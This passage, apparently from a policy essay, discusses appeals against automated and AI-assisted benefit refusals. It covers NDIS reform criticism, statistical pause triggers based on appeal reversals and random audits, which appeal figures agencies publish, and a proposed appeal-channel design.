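Agency staff may also have little power to correct a plan. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) describes a planned assessment tool called I-CAN version 6. Staff would use it when interviewing people, but they could not change the plan it generated. They could only request a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said the system was not automated because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a human makes a process less automated only if that person has power over the outcome.

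Brennan and colleagues also criticized a bill to reform the scheme. As introduced, it allowed computers to make decisions that require discretion. Only the agency's chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one, and the bill did not let the chief executive delegate that power. At ten minutes per request, a chief executive who spent 40 hours a week on nothing else could decide 240 requests a week.

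These criticisms may not all apply to the final law. The House of Representatives amended the bill on July 1, and more changes followed, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Parliament passed the bill on August 19. Brennan and colleagues traced the limit on the tribunal to the planned rules rather than the bill, so changing the bill would not necessarily remove the limit. In late August, NDIS (2026) told participants that they could keep using their plans as usual while the reforms were introduced gradually.

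### When should reversals stop the model?

Agencies can also use successful appeals to find problems that affect other cases. One state told the HHS Office of Inspector General that outside reviews had helped it deal with clinical criteria that often led to reversals. MACPAC reports that officials monitoring refusals in another state found an unclear state policy and corrected it. Both states depended on someone noticing the pattern and acting on it, and Robodebt continued because officials did not act on the pattern in its cases.

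One kind of pause trigger suspends a formula after 100 people win appeals for the same reason, as in the earlier example. There seems to be no published test of such a rule, but we can work out its possible effects.

Suppose an agency issues 1,000 refusals a week. Reviewers normally reverse 56 of them on appeal and record one of 14 reasons for each reversal, or about four per reason. If the numbers vary only by chance, a trigger set at 10 reversals in a week for any one reason would go off by mistake about six times a year, and one set at 12 about twice every three years.

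Now suppose a software update causes 200 people a week to be wrongly refused for the same reason. If 20% of them appeal and reviewers reverse 90% of the refusals they appeal, there will be 36 extra reversals a week, more than enough to reach 12 once the appeal decisions start coming in.

If only 2% appeal, the agency will see fewer than four extra reversals a week. It would then take an average of about 12 weeks to reach the trigger, wrongly refusing about 2,400 people in that time. A trigger based on appeals is therefore least effective where people rarely appeal.

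Staff could find the fault much faster by also checking 50 randomly chosen refusals a week against the original records. About 10 of the 50 would contain the new error. A second trigger, set at six errors of the same kind, would have a better than 95% chance of catching the fault in the first week.

A pause also has drawbacks, because staff have to decide cases without the tool and claimants may wait longer. The agency could limit the harm by stopping only the tool's recommendations to refuse. It might also try to avoid a pause by recording one fault under several reasons or settling cases before a formal reversal. The tribunal should therefore record the reasons, and settlements should count toward a pause.

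### Which figures should an agency publish?

The rule that lets American insurers publish reversal rates without the number of appeals has other gaps. According to KFF, most insurers use their own formats, and some HealthCare.gov insurers report only national figures, so people can't compare the plans available in their state.

Totals can also hide a serious problem in one group. Private Medicare plans refused 12% of nursing facility requests overall, but HHS OIG found that they refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% for everyone else. Some of that difference may have a good explanation, but someone who saw only the 12% wouldn't know to look for one.

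It is less certain that publication changes how institutions behave. One state official told MACPAC that the public seemed to make little use of the state's report, though officials found the data useful for monitoring. Officials in two other states thought publication helped hold plans accountable.

### A channel for the warehouse worker's benefit

An agency that uses AI to summarize disability claims and recommend decisions could combine these choices in one appeal channel. The table separates the parts supported by some evidence from those based on judgment.

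| Part | Design | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sent by post and electronically, with reasons and a list of records the AI summary used or left out | Patients and advocates report late and vague notices | The list of records |
| Help | Fixed fee for a representative from the first application | Early help brought faster awards in US disability claims | Whether a fixed fee would work as well |
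| Default route | One form, an internal check within 14 days, then automatic referral to a tribunal | Medicare Advantage comparison, with many confounders | The 14-day limit |
| Reviews without an appeal | 200 likely errors a week, chosen by software | None for this design | The number, based on the worked example |
| Reviewer | Reads the original records, accepts new evidence, decides before seeing the AI's answer and can award the benefit | Experiments on anchoring, and veterans' cases that went back without a new result | Full power to award |
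| Deadline | 60 days from delivery to appeal, and 30 days to request continued payments | Interviews suggesting that 10 days is too short | Both limits |
| Continued payments | Existing benefits continue, with repayment only for dishonest claims | None on how many people would use it | The whole rule |
| Pause | 12 reversals or six sampled errors of the same kind in a week | None from a working system | The numbers, based on the calculation above |
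| Published figures | Counts of refusals, appeals and reversals by reason, group and model version, plus total waits and the error rate in a random sample | Existing reports leave out several of these | Whether publication improves decisions |

The most expensive parts are the automatic referrals and the 200 weekly reviews. An agency with little money could start with the notice and the random sample, then use the sample's error rate to decide whether the other reviews are worth their cost.

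Under this design, the warehouse worker's letter would list her specialist's report among the records that the AI summary left out. She would tick a box saying it mattered and return the form. If the internal reviewer still refused her, her file would go to the tribunal without another request from her, and the tribunal could award the benefit itself. The agency would then count her case toward the 12 that stop the tool from recommending refusals.
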